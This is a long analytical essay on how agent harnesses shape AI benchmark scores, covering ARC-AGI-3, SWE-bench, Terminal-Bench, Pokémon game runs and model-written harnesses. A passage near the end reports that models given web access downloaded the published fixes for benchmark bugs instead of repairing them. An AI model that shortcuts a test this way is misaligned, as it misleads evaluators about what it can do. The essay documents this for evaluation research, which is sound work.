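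Others were more careful that day. Buntz (2026) put the lower score first in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the programmer Simon Willison named the harness when he gave the higher score.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI changed its figure from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live announcement. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for max effort and 99.9% for high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched from the max-effort score to the high-effort one.

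A claim about Claude Opus 5 compares scores from two different sets of games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, achieved with the vendor's own harness, with the model's official 30.16%. But the announcement says the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which is the size of the public set, and the official score is for the semi-private set. The vendor cites no outside verification. The result is not on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and a listing there would not verify it, because scores on the public games are self-reported. The leaderboard lists three other systems with scores of 99% or more on those games, one at a cost of $400.

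ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of general intelligence, because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

The Strands harness adds every board and move to a log file, so the model doesn't have to decide what to record. Whenever the harness needs more moves, its code creates a new agent without the old conversation. The model then searches the log, writes and runs scripts, and saves its next moves to another file. If the vendor's figure is right, a model that repeatedly loses its conversation can play almost perfectly as long as it has a complete log.

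### Imposed amnesia or a fair test?

The model may have scored low with the official harness because the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to have that reasoning available later, and its products work the same way. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move would play badly, but that wouldn't show that the player couldn't learn chess. ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories from move to move, so a test that takes away the model's memory is a poor comparison with people.

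In ARC Prize's interpretation, a general intelligence should cope with a plain interface. The Standard harness provides everything a player needs to solve the games. In the version the paper describes, the model's instructions include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model that needs its plan later can write it down. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, lists memory among the capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires, so software that manages the model's memory does part of what the benchmark was supposed to test.

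Astra's results partly support this second view. With the Standard harness, it scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, although both had to rely on their notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. In one game, the entry "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and which way it was facing. Better notes probably don't explain the whole difference, but deciding what to write down is a skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same opportunity to use it.

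ARC Prize's other evidence for a plain interface is weaker. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The paper concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to new ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also describes the 97.1% as a result on a known game. According to the paper, though, neither game was among the three the researchers had used, so the harness transferred to one new game and failed on the other. Retained reasoning and compaction also contain no strategy for the games, so the concern about custom strategies does not apply to them.

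The amnesia interpretation is better for judging the claim that language models cannot learn during a task, because the Provider Adapter only preserves what the model has already observed and worked out. ARC Prize's interpretation is better for judging a claim that Astra can adapt to any reasonable working conditions. Astra did much worse when it had to manage its own notes, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to use it with unfamiliar software.

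### What notes do not supply

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would leave much of Patel's argument unanswered, because the games are short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, but Patel is concerned with what an employee learns over months. ARC Prize also designs each game to be unlike the others, so a player gains little by remembering the previous one.

Over longer periods, a person or system has to choose what to record before knowing what will matter. An experimental feature in OpenAI's coding agent lets Astra keep notes and search the full text of its earlier context windows, to save details that compaction might omit, such as why an earlier fix failed. *PRO-LONG* (2026), the research behind the Strands harness, goes further by having the harness record everything and the model search the record with code, even when the record exceeds 100,000 lines.

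A model that repeatedly rewrites its notes can do worse than one with no notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a model that kept a growing set of notes on how to do tasks in simulated apps. In a single rewrite, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without notes.

Notes can also be wrong or out of date. In *Continual Harness*, Karten gives every entry in an agent's memory a confidence level, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule the agent has repeatedly confirmed, so that weak guesses don't dominate later decisions. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) tested whether agents could replace old facts with newer, contradictory ones. When a question required combining several updated facts, every method tested was less than 10%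 accurate. Newer models may do better than those of 2025, but a larger memory store would not remove the difficulty.

Storage alone is not enough. OpenClaw, an agent with both memory and code execution, scored only 5.2% on the public games on the ARC Prize leaderboard in May 2026.

Another problem, illustrated by Patel's saxophone example, is that some skills are hard to put into words. Software agents can partly solve this by saving a skill as a program. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. An agent can run such a program on its next attempt without relearning anything. This doesn't help with skills that nobody knows how to program, such as judging when a client's polite email means the client is about to leave.

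Notes have one advantage over human experience in that another model can read them. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), from the agent software company Agno, describes giving the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash the manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Gemini's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, and it used a third as many output tokens per game, according to Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*. These are the company's own figures for the public games, and they don't show whether the manuals would help with a game that GPT-5.6 had never played.

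Changing the weights would avoid some of these problems. The assistant wouldn't have to find the right note at the right moment, and what it had learned would take up no space in its context. The main difficulty is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knows, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught a model new facts in three ways and measured its score on an older set of questions. The score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the network. It fell by 11% when the researchers changed only the few parts of a special memory layer most relevant to the new facts.

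Frozen weights are therefore partly an engineering choice that protects a model's existing knowledge, and not a permanent feature of language models. One agent on ARC Prize's leaderboard already carries changed weights from game to game. Its reported score on the public games is 63.1%, lower than several agents that rely on logs and files, but the entries use different models, so we can't tell from the scores which kind of memory is better. A fair test of Patel's claim would give the same model the same job for several months, once with notes and once with changing weights, and compare how much each version improved.

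## How much of a score belongs to the harness

Changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A score change like this, with the model held fixed, is a harness effect. A single harness effect does not show whether another model would gain as much, or whether choosing a better model would matter more. Answering those questions takes a crossed experiment, in which researchers run every model in every harness on the same tasks.

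The results form a grid of scores for each model with each harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, measures a model's contribution by its average score across all harnesses, relative to the average of the whole grid. It measures a harness's contribution the same way, by averaging across models. The remaining variation includes the interaction, which is the extent to which a harness suits some models better than others, and random variation between identical runs. Researchers can separate the two only if they run each model-harness pair more than once.

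### Two models in two harnesses

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks because comparable results were scarce. They found that earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks.

One of the benchmarks asks agents to fix 50 real problems in open-source software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes four scores from it, and the leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists the same figures. SWE-Agent is a specialised harness for editing code, while HAL Generalist is meant for many kinds of task.

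| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

Both models score 34 points higher with SWE-Agent than with HAL Generalist, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-5 in either harness. The interaction between model and harness is therefore zero, and every score can be calculated exactly from the averages. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 11 points above the overall average of 40% and SWE-Agent averages 17 points above it, so together they score 40 + 11 + 17 = 68%. A developer who replaces both parts of the weakest system gains 56 points, 34 of them from the harness, whichever part they replace first.

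Many studies report shares of variance instead of points. Variance uses squared distances from the average, which enlarges the share of the bigger effect. Here the harness contributes 17² = 289 and the model 11² = 121, so the harness accounts for 70% of the variance but 61% of the points.

The exact zero is a coincidence. Each score comes from one run, and each task is worth 2 points. Treating the four runs as independent samples gives the interaction a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 points. The zero also depends on measuring in points. In relative terms, SWE-Agent doubled Claude's score but nearly quadrupled GPT-5's.

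### Why credit cannot always be divided

Suppose GPT-5 had scored 40% with HAL Generalist instead of 12%, and the other three scores stayed the same. SWE-Agent would still add 34 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, but only 6 to GPT-5's. Claude would lead by 22 points with SWE-Agent and trail by 6 with HAL Generalist.

Moving from GPT-5 in HAL Generalist to Claude in SWE-Agent would then gain 28 points. The harness's share of that gain depends on whether the developer changes the harness or the model first. Changing the harness first adds 6 points, and changing the model then adds 22. Changing the model first lowers the score by 6 points, and changing the harness then adds 34. Averaging the two orders credits the harness with 20 points and the model with 8, but this split is a convention, and other splits are also consistent with the scores.

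Real grids contain interactions of this kind. On the same leaderboard, the gap between the two harnesses is 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort and 16 points for Claude Opus 4. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of two newer models reversed between harnesses on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% in a harness called OpenHands and 30.2% in a leaner one called PI. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in PI. The change from an 8-point lead for Claude to a 30-point deficit is about three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, although it is also the most striking of many comparisons in the study.

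Li and colleagues read the run records to find out why harnesses suit some models better than others. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting without an error message. Astra set its own limits on most of its commands, which protected it. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 was repeating an edit command without the text to insert. In one such run, Kimi had finished designing a solution but sent the same faulty edit four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi wrote any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

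Kimi wrote the faulty command, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi corrected it. Better behaviour by either might have saved the attempt, so the practical question is which one is easier to change. Assigning each a percentage of the failure would not be useful.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among frontier models of similar ability. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude nearly the reverse from tests of scientific agents. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, find small differences in success but very large ones in cost. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tests harnesses on questions for a general assistant. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ask whether switching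 to a new harness changes results more than rerunning the old one.

| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 similar models, 3 deliberately different harnesses | 100 software tasks, two runs | The harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, the model by 2.5 to 5 |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 3 models of very different strength, 2 simple harnesses | Eight scientific domains | The harness explained 1.5% of explained variance, the model's reasoning ability 41.4% |
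| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 open-source harnesses | 50 command-line tasks, one run | Success differed by 0 to 8 points, tokens per solved task about fortyfold |
| Starace | 5 models, 3 harnesses | 139 questions, three attempts | The harness moved one model's score by up to 28 points |
| Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Fail*) | 4 main models, 4 general-purpose harnesses | Six benchmarks | The ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark |
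| Li and colleagues | 5 models, 4 harnesses, plus 2 vendors' own | Three benchmarks | The ranking of models changed with the harness |
| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 widely used harnesses | Up to 492 software tasks, with reruns | Changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as a rerun |

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of models and harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built their harnesses to differ. The weakest harness did not compress long histories or retry failed commands. The strongest did both, checked each step, and could return to an earlier state. Their published grid of scores implies that average differences between harnesses account for nearly 90% of the variance in scores and average differences between models for only 3%.

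Ríos-García and colleagues made nearly the opposite choices. Their models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both of their harnesses were simple loops that returned tool results to the model. Their 41.4% is the share associated with reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate sets of questions in each domain. It does not directly measure everything that differs between models. The domain and scope of the task accounted for another 30.1%.

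A share of variance therefore depends on which models and harnesses are compared. If Zhang, Xu and colleagues had added an old model such as GPT-3.5, the model's share would probably have risen without any change to the harnesses. They acknowledge that their ratio is not universal and limit their claim to comparable frontier models. But they also write that harness gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are much larger than the spread among models in either harness, which the leaderboard's scores contradict. With SWE-Agent alone, scores range from 6% or less for DeepSeek R1 to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort. This spread of at least 66 points is wider than the largest harness gap they cite, nearly 48 points.

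A harness's effect on the score also depends on the tasks. On software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only half as much with HAL Generalist as with SWE-Agent. But on GAIA, whose questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, it scored 75% with HAL Generalist and 31% with another harness, HF Open Deep Research, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the range of model effects across many benchmarks is 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. Its calculation gives each harness the same effect on every benchmark, so a harness that helps on some tasks and hurts on others can appear to make little difference.

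A good match between a model and a harness may not carry over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues calculated interactions between the two for "valid completion", meaning that a run ends normally and leaves a result the evaluator can read, whether or not it is correct. They found that a pair could do better than the averages for its model and harness predict on one benchmark and worse on another.

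Starace's 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions excludes runs ended by a software fault, which affected many of Claude's runs in two of the harnesses. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The baseline harness also had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Tools are part of the harness, so the gap is still a harness effect, but it does not show how much came from the tools and how much from adding separate planning and review steps. For GPT-5.5, the harnesses differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

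Averaging across models can also hide large harness effects. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents follow conduct rules for banks. Average compliance was between 87.3% and 92.1% for all five harnesses. Yet qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of four models when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The test for an interaction between model and harness was only suggestive (p = 0.07). In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, scores varied across harnesses by 22.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by less than one point for GLM-5.1.

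### The same success at a different price

Vats and Golev gave their three harnesses nearly identical system prompts. Harnesses usually differ in their prompts, so this may partly explain why success rates were so close. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in the Goose harness and 50% in OpenCode. But it used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, including tokens spent on failures.

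OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns, so most of the gap must have come from the amount of text in each turn. The harnesses report tokens slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 40.

A cheaper harness can also score higher. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task. Comparing what systems can do on a fixed budget may therefore show a large harness effect that comparing success rates would miss.

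### How much is random variation

If a developer changes the harness and the score rises by four points, the new harness may not be the cause. Liu and Han measured how often outcomes change anyway by rerunning the same model in the same harness. In the median comparison, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in their set, and rerunning the same harness altered the same share. With 45 tasks, a study would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

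On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code, an elaborate commercial harness, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one, differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. Larger gaps appeared with particular combinations of harness and model. With one Qwen model, whose replies sometimes hit the length limit, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below both of the others because it does not prompt the model to continue. On the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model.

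These results weaken some of the evidence for changes in rank. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, but two of the six depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in one harness. Half a point is a single outcome in 200 attempts, so the two models would have tied if that outcome had gone the other way.

Poor setup can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the lower score would probably blame the harness, or perhaps the model, instead of the connection.

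### Reliable for systems, unreliable for models

The same scores can rank complete systems reliably but rank the models inside them poorly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They calculated how reliably each of its nine benchmarks ranks fixed pairs of model and harness, and how reliably it ranks models when the harness can vary. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for the pairs, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models.

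The reliability coefficient is the share of variance that is relevant to the ranking:

reliability = signal / (signal + noise).

The generalizability coefficient equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the averages that testing under all the relevant conditions would give. It is 1 when the scores rank everything perfectly and close to 0 when the ranking is mostly due to chance or to the particular test conditions.

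What counts as signal depends on the question. For someone choosing a complete system, an unusually good match between a model and a harness is a real advantage. For someone comparing models, it is noise, because it would disappear in another harness. With *n* tasks and *h* harnesses, Hardy and colleagues use

systems: (M + H + MH) / (M + H + MH + (MT + HT + E)/*n*)

models: M / (M + MH/*h* + MT/*n* + E/(*nh*)).

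M is the variance between models, H is the variance between harnesses, and MH is their interaction. MT and HT measure how much better models and harnesses do on some tasks than on others, and E is the remaining variation. H does not appear in the formula for models because a harness that helps every model equally does not change the models' ranking.

An invented example shows why more tasks do not solve the problem. Suppose M, H, MH, MT and HT are all 1, and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 0.97 for systems and 0.64 for models. An unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for models only to 0.67, because MH/*h* would still be 0.5. Using eight harnesses with the original 50 tasks would raise the reliability for models to 0.87.

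The problem resembles an exam with two examiners who prefer different styles of answer. Adding questions shows more precisely what those two examiners think of each student, but their preferences still influence the ranking, and adding examiners would help reduce that influence.

The real benchmarks follow this pattern. Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, has 300 tasks and two harnesses. Its reliability for ranking models is 0.148, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it to 0.153. The gain would not exceed 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine raises the projected reliability more, from about 0.44 to 0.75, because advantages specific to one benchmark partly cancel out.

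These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two harnesses agree on the order of the models. Their estimate for Online Mind2Web is 0.15, but the 95% interval runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Low agreement can also mean that the models are about equally good, in which case no test would rank them consistently.

### What a system's score reveals about the bare model

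A system's success shows that its model can do the work the harness left to it. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the model itself started 180 of 192 responses to a failure. Most of these were diagnoses or targeted repairs, and most of those worked. This is good evidence that current models can find and fix their own mistakes when they see the error message, but not that they would notice the same mistakes without one.

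Failure in a single harness is weak evidence of a limit on the model. Claude Opus 5 solved 30% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI but 57% in OpenHands, so the lower score cannot be the most the model can do. Even the higher score is only the best among the harnesses the researchers tried. The evidence for a limit is stronger when a model fails in several harnesses that work properly for other models, especially if it makes the same mistake each time.

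*SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, concludes that a model's score is meaningful only if its harness is specified. This is right for models whose scores are close, but some differences are large enough to persist when the harness changes. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro never scored above 9.5% in any harness, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra always scored at least 30%. These results are enough to infer that DeepSeek's model is weaker on these tasks, at least in harnesses like these, but not to establish whether Claude or Astra is the better model.

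A model can't get a score on an agent task without a harness, because something has to run its commands. Mini-SWE-agent is close to the minimum, with a single command-line tool and no compaction, but it still involves choices, such as ending a run when the history no longer fits in the context window. A researcher could instead paste the relevant files into a prompt and ask for a corrected version, but someone would first have to find those files, which is often a large part of the job.

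The harness also affects what a test measures by controlling what the model can access. When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs, the models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. The models could still run commands and edit files, but they now had to repair the software themselves.

"A bare model cannot fix a bug in a software project" is trivially true, because a bare model cannot open the project. A more useful claim, which researchers can test, would be that a model cannot fix the bug with only a command line and its own history. The close scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent suggest that a more elaborate harness would add little on many software tasks.

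## Task pipelines built by people

With only a command line, a model has to work out for itself how to go about a repair. In other systems people have already done that. They divide the task into steps, choose a tool for each step and write the checks in between, and the model does the work inside each step. When such a pipeline succeeds, a sceptic can object as follows:

1. People broke the task down, chose the tools and wrote the checks.
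2. Breaking the task down was the hard part.
3. The success is therefore evidence of human intelligence and reveals little about the model.

The smuggled-intelligence objection applies to MAKER's million moves in the Tower of Hanoi, because people supplied the strategy, and to AlphaEvolve's discoveries, because people wrote the evaluators.

Anyone who can read the code can check what the model did and what the harness did. People mostly dispute which part was hard. A large harness effect does not settle this, because a harness can raise a score by containing the solution or by letting a model with weak vision read the screen.

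The objection is older than language models. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1999 that Kasparov's real opponent had been "a team of engineers and programmers".

Searle was right that Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. But nobody on the team could have beaten Kasparov in a match, and nobody had worked out the moves after the opening in advance. The machine chose those moves using the team's formula for evaluating positions. The knowledge didn't have to come from people, either. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting from the rules and playing against itself, learned to play better than a leading program with a hand-tuned formula.

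### What the Pokémon harnesses supplied

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games in which the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and fights a series of battles. Many children finish them. In 2025 several developers streamed language models playing these games, each with a different harness.

An engineer unaffiliated with Google built the harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro and described it on the project's page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025). The harness laid a grid over each screenshot and added facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position and details of the map. It also kept a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. Gemini could call on two other instances of itself, one to plan routes and one to solve boulder-pushing puzzles. Every 25 turns, another instance reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next.

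Claude's harness, built by David Hershey of Anthropic, also supplied text from the game's memory. Its navigation tool walked the character to any reachable square Claude picked on the screen. In spring 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude, using about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. The LessWrong post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* concludes that these figures don't show which model is better, because the harnesses differed too much.

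The developer of the Gemini project agreed and asked viewers not to treat it as a benchmark. He admitted to intervening during the first run while he was still building the harness. He said his only specific hint was to tell Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He defended the text map by arguing that people form mental maps as they play, which models could not yet do.

When Gemini was stuck in a maze in the game's Rocket Hideout, the developer told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. In April he added the route-planning helper, and Gemini got through. The helper had to find the route itself, since none was stored in it. Its prompt had it simulate breadth-first search, a textbook method that checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on.

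The first complete run took more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. A second run took about 406 hours. It used the finished harness from the start but also a newer version of the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the harness alone.

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that without a refined harness, the 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to leave the game's first room. *Research Notes*, which describes trying three models on Pokémon Red, considers adding a separate "Navigation Claude" and calls the idea "a lot of spoon-feeding". It also reports that the models' vision was very bad. Many of the aids in such harnesses were therefore probably making up for poor sight as well as poor planning.

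### Playing from the screen alone

By mid-2026 the aids were no longer necessary. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a "vision-only" harness. Anthropic said the same of Claude Fable 5, and that earlier Claude models had needed a complex helper harness.

Neither company gives much detail. OpenAI's article doesn't give a step count or describe the harness. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*, the blogger Qingze Hu complains that Anthropic didn't publish the code, cost or number of attempts. "Vision-only" presumably rules out text from the game's memory, but the term doesn't exclude notes, summaries or advice on how to play.

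Even so, the change since 2025 is large. Hu cites VideoGameBench, an earlier test using raw screenshots and button presses, in which the best models completed at most 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal. That test ran in real time, which penalises slow models, but slowness is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.9% and a finished game.

Hu also found that Fable 5 knew FireRed before playing it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu reports that the model wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an item the player must deliver early on, 141 turns before the game showed it. The harness contained no walkthrough, but the model had memorised walkthroughs in training. A plan written by people can therefore reach a system through the weights as well as the harness.

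OpenAI mentions a case in which this is less likely. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the general-purpose Codex harness, beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model may have known the first game in the series, but nobody could have written a guide to that challenge in time for its training.

### A repair pipeline with fixed steps

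CodeR, a software repair system from 2024, is closer to what the objection describes. Its designers wrote the possible plans in advance. Different instances of a model reproduce the bug, locate the fault, edit the code and test the result, following the order in the chosen plan.

Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4, using an early harness that retrieved relevant files, solved 2.7% of the 300 real software problems in SWE-bench Lite. With CodeR, which follows a hand-made plan, it solved 28.3%. The early harness also did not let the model run code, so the plan is not the only possible cause of the gain.

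CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a harness adapted to the benchmark, and 6.7% with AutoGPT, a general-purpose one. About two-thirds of the successes therefore depended on what people had built for this kind of task, although the harness would have reproduced nothing without a model.

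### Four tests of credit

Four tests can help to show whether the hard part of a task was in the harness.

The substitution test keeps the harness and replaces the model with a weaker one. If the weaker model does as well, the harness was probably solving most of the problem. At the extreme, people program the whole solution, as with a bot that finished Pokémon Red in under two hours in 2017 without a language model. The harnesses used with language models contained less of the solution. GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps and the older o3 in 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. If both used the same harness, the stronger model reduced the number of steps by nearly two-thirds.

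The transfer test applies an unchanged harness to a new task. Deep Blue fails because its formula was useless for anything except chess. CodeR passes for new bugs, since it used the same plans on 300 different problems, but it would not help with a Pokémon game. The Gemini project's harness also completed Pokémon Yellow Legacy and Crystal, according to the software repository of Karten and colleagues. But these games are closely related to Blue, and a helper for boulder puzzles has few uses outside the series.

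The authorship test identifies who wrote the plan for the particular problem. For CodeR, people set the order of the steps, but nobody told GPT-4 which line of a program was wrong. Gemini chose its own destinations and routes. Fable 5's plan in FireRed came partly from the people who wrote the walkthroughs.

Finally, the removal test takes out parts one at a time and measures how much worse the system performs. Hu did this in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* by deleting the harness's rule about keeping notes and its advice on button presses. Over 2,000 decisions, Fable 5 played faster than it had in FireRed. The game had changed too, so this is only weak evidence that the deleted instructions were unnecessary.

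The tests often credit different parties for the same success:

| Test | GPT-4 with CodeR | Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pokémon Blue | Claude Fable 5 on FireRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Unclear | Probably the model, going by GPT-5 and o3 | The model, since those of 2025 barely started |
| Transfer | The model for each new bug, people for the general method | Partly the harness | The model, at least within the series |
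| Authorship | People for the steps, the model for each fix | Mostly the model | The model and the guides it had read |
| Removal | The harness | The harness | The model |

Gemini got through the maze only after the developer added the helper, so by the removal test, the harness gets the credit. But the helper was Gemini itself, and it worked out the route, which makes the success the model's by the authorship test. The removal test identifies what a system needs, but a necessary part may not be the one that takes intelligence.

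The disagreement runs in the opposite direction for Fable 5. Removing the maps and navigation tools did not stop it, but it partly followed a plan that people had written. Relying on the removal test alone would overstate how much of the planning the model did.

The authorship test comes closest to the objection, because the objection is about who broke the task into steps. The test has to cover plans the model learned in training as well as those in the harness. By this test, the objection is strong against MAKER, fairly strong against CodeR, and weak against Gemini's run, where most of the aids supplied locations and the model still had to decide where to go and how to fight.

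### When a model writes the harness

The objection that people's design work deserves the credit should no longer hold when a model does the design. In 2025 a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested letting the models build their own Pokémon harness. The author replied that current models probably could not, because they did not seem to understand their own flaws. Within about a year, several research groups had models writing harnesses.

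In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) use a coding agent to write harnesses, where a harness is the program that controls what information another model receives and what is kept for later use. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, can open the code, scores and complete run records of every earlier attempt. It looks for the causes of failures and writes new harnesses. The system tests them, saves the results and repeats the process. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses.

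One experiment involved sorting texts into categories, such as the criminal charge that fits a case description. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 48.6% accuracy with the best harness found, compared with 40.9% with the best hand-designed one. When the search could use only code and scores, the median harness reached 34.6%. When it could also use the run records, the median harness reached 50.0% on the same measure.

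People supplied the starting harnesses, the scoring rule and the practice tasks, but they did not design the winning harness. The intelligence in it came largely from Claude Opus 4.6, not from GPT-OSS-120B, the model whose score improved. A version of the objection therefore still applies to GPT-OSS-120B, with Claude in place of the human designers.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, avoid this complication by using GPT-5.4 in every role. Their method, AHE, starts from a harness with a single command-line tool. GPT-5.4 attempts all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice. A second instance reads the run records and reports why attempts failed. A third edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix. In the next round, the system checks these predictions and reverses edits that did not work.

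After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's own Codex harness. About a third of the fixes the model predicted occurred, five times as many as expected by chance. The model was much worse at predicting which tasks an edit would break.

Lin and colleagues also added the new parts to the original harness one at a time. The stored lessons alone raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the code that intervenes between steps by 2.2, while the new instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 gained by the whole package. Several parts made the model recheck its work, so using them together wasted steps. When parts overlap in this way, the removal test can't show how much of the total gain came from each one.

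The substitution test gives a clearer result. With the same finished harness, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 41.6%, about 35 points below GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored only 7 points lower with the original harness than with the finished one. Most of the success therefore depended on the model that did the tasks.

### Did the harness get better in general?

AHE raised the number of successes in 178 attempts from 124 to 137. It chose its best round by the scores on these same tasks, so some of the gain may be luck or overfitting to those tasks.

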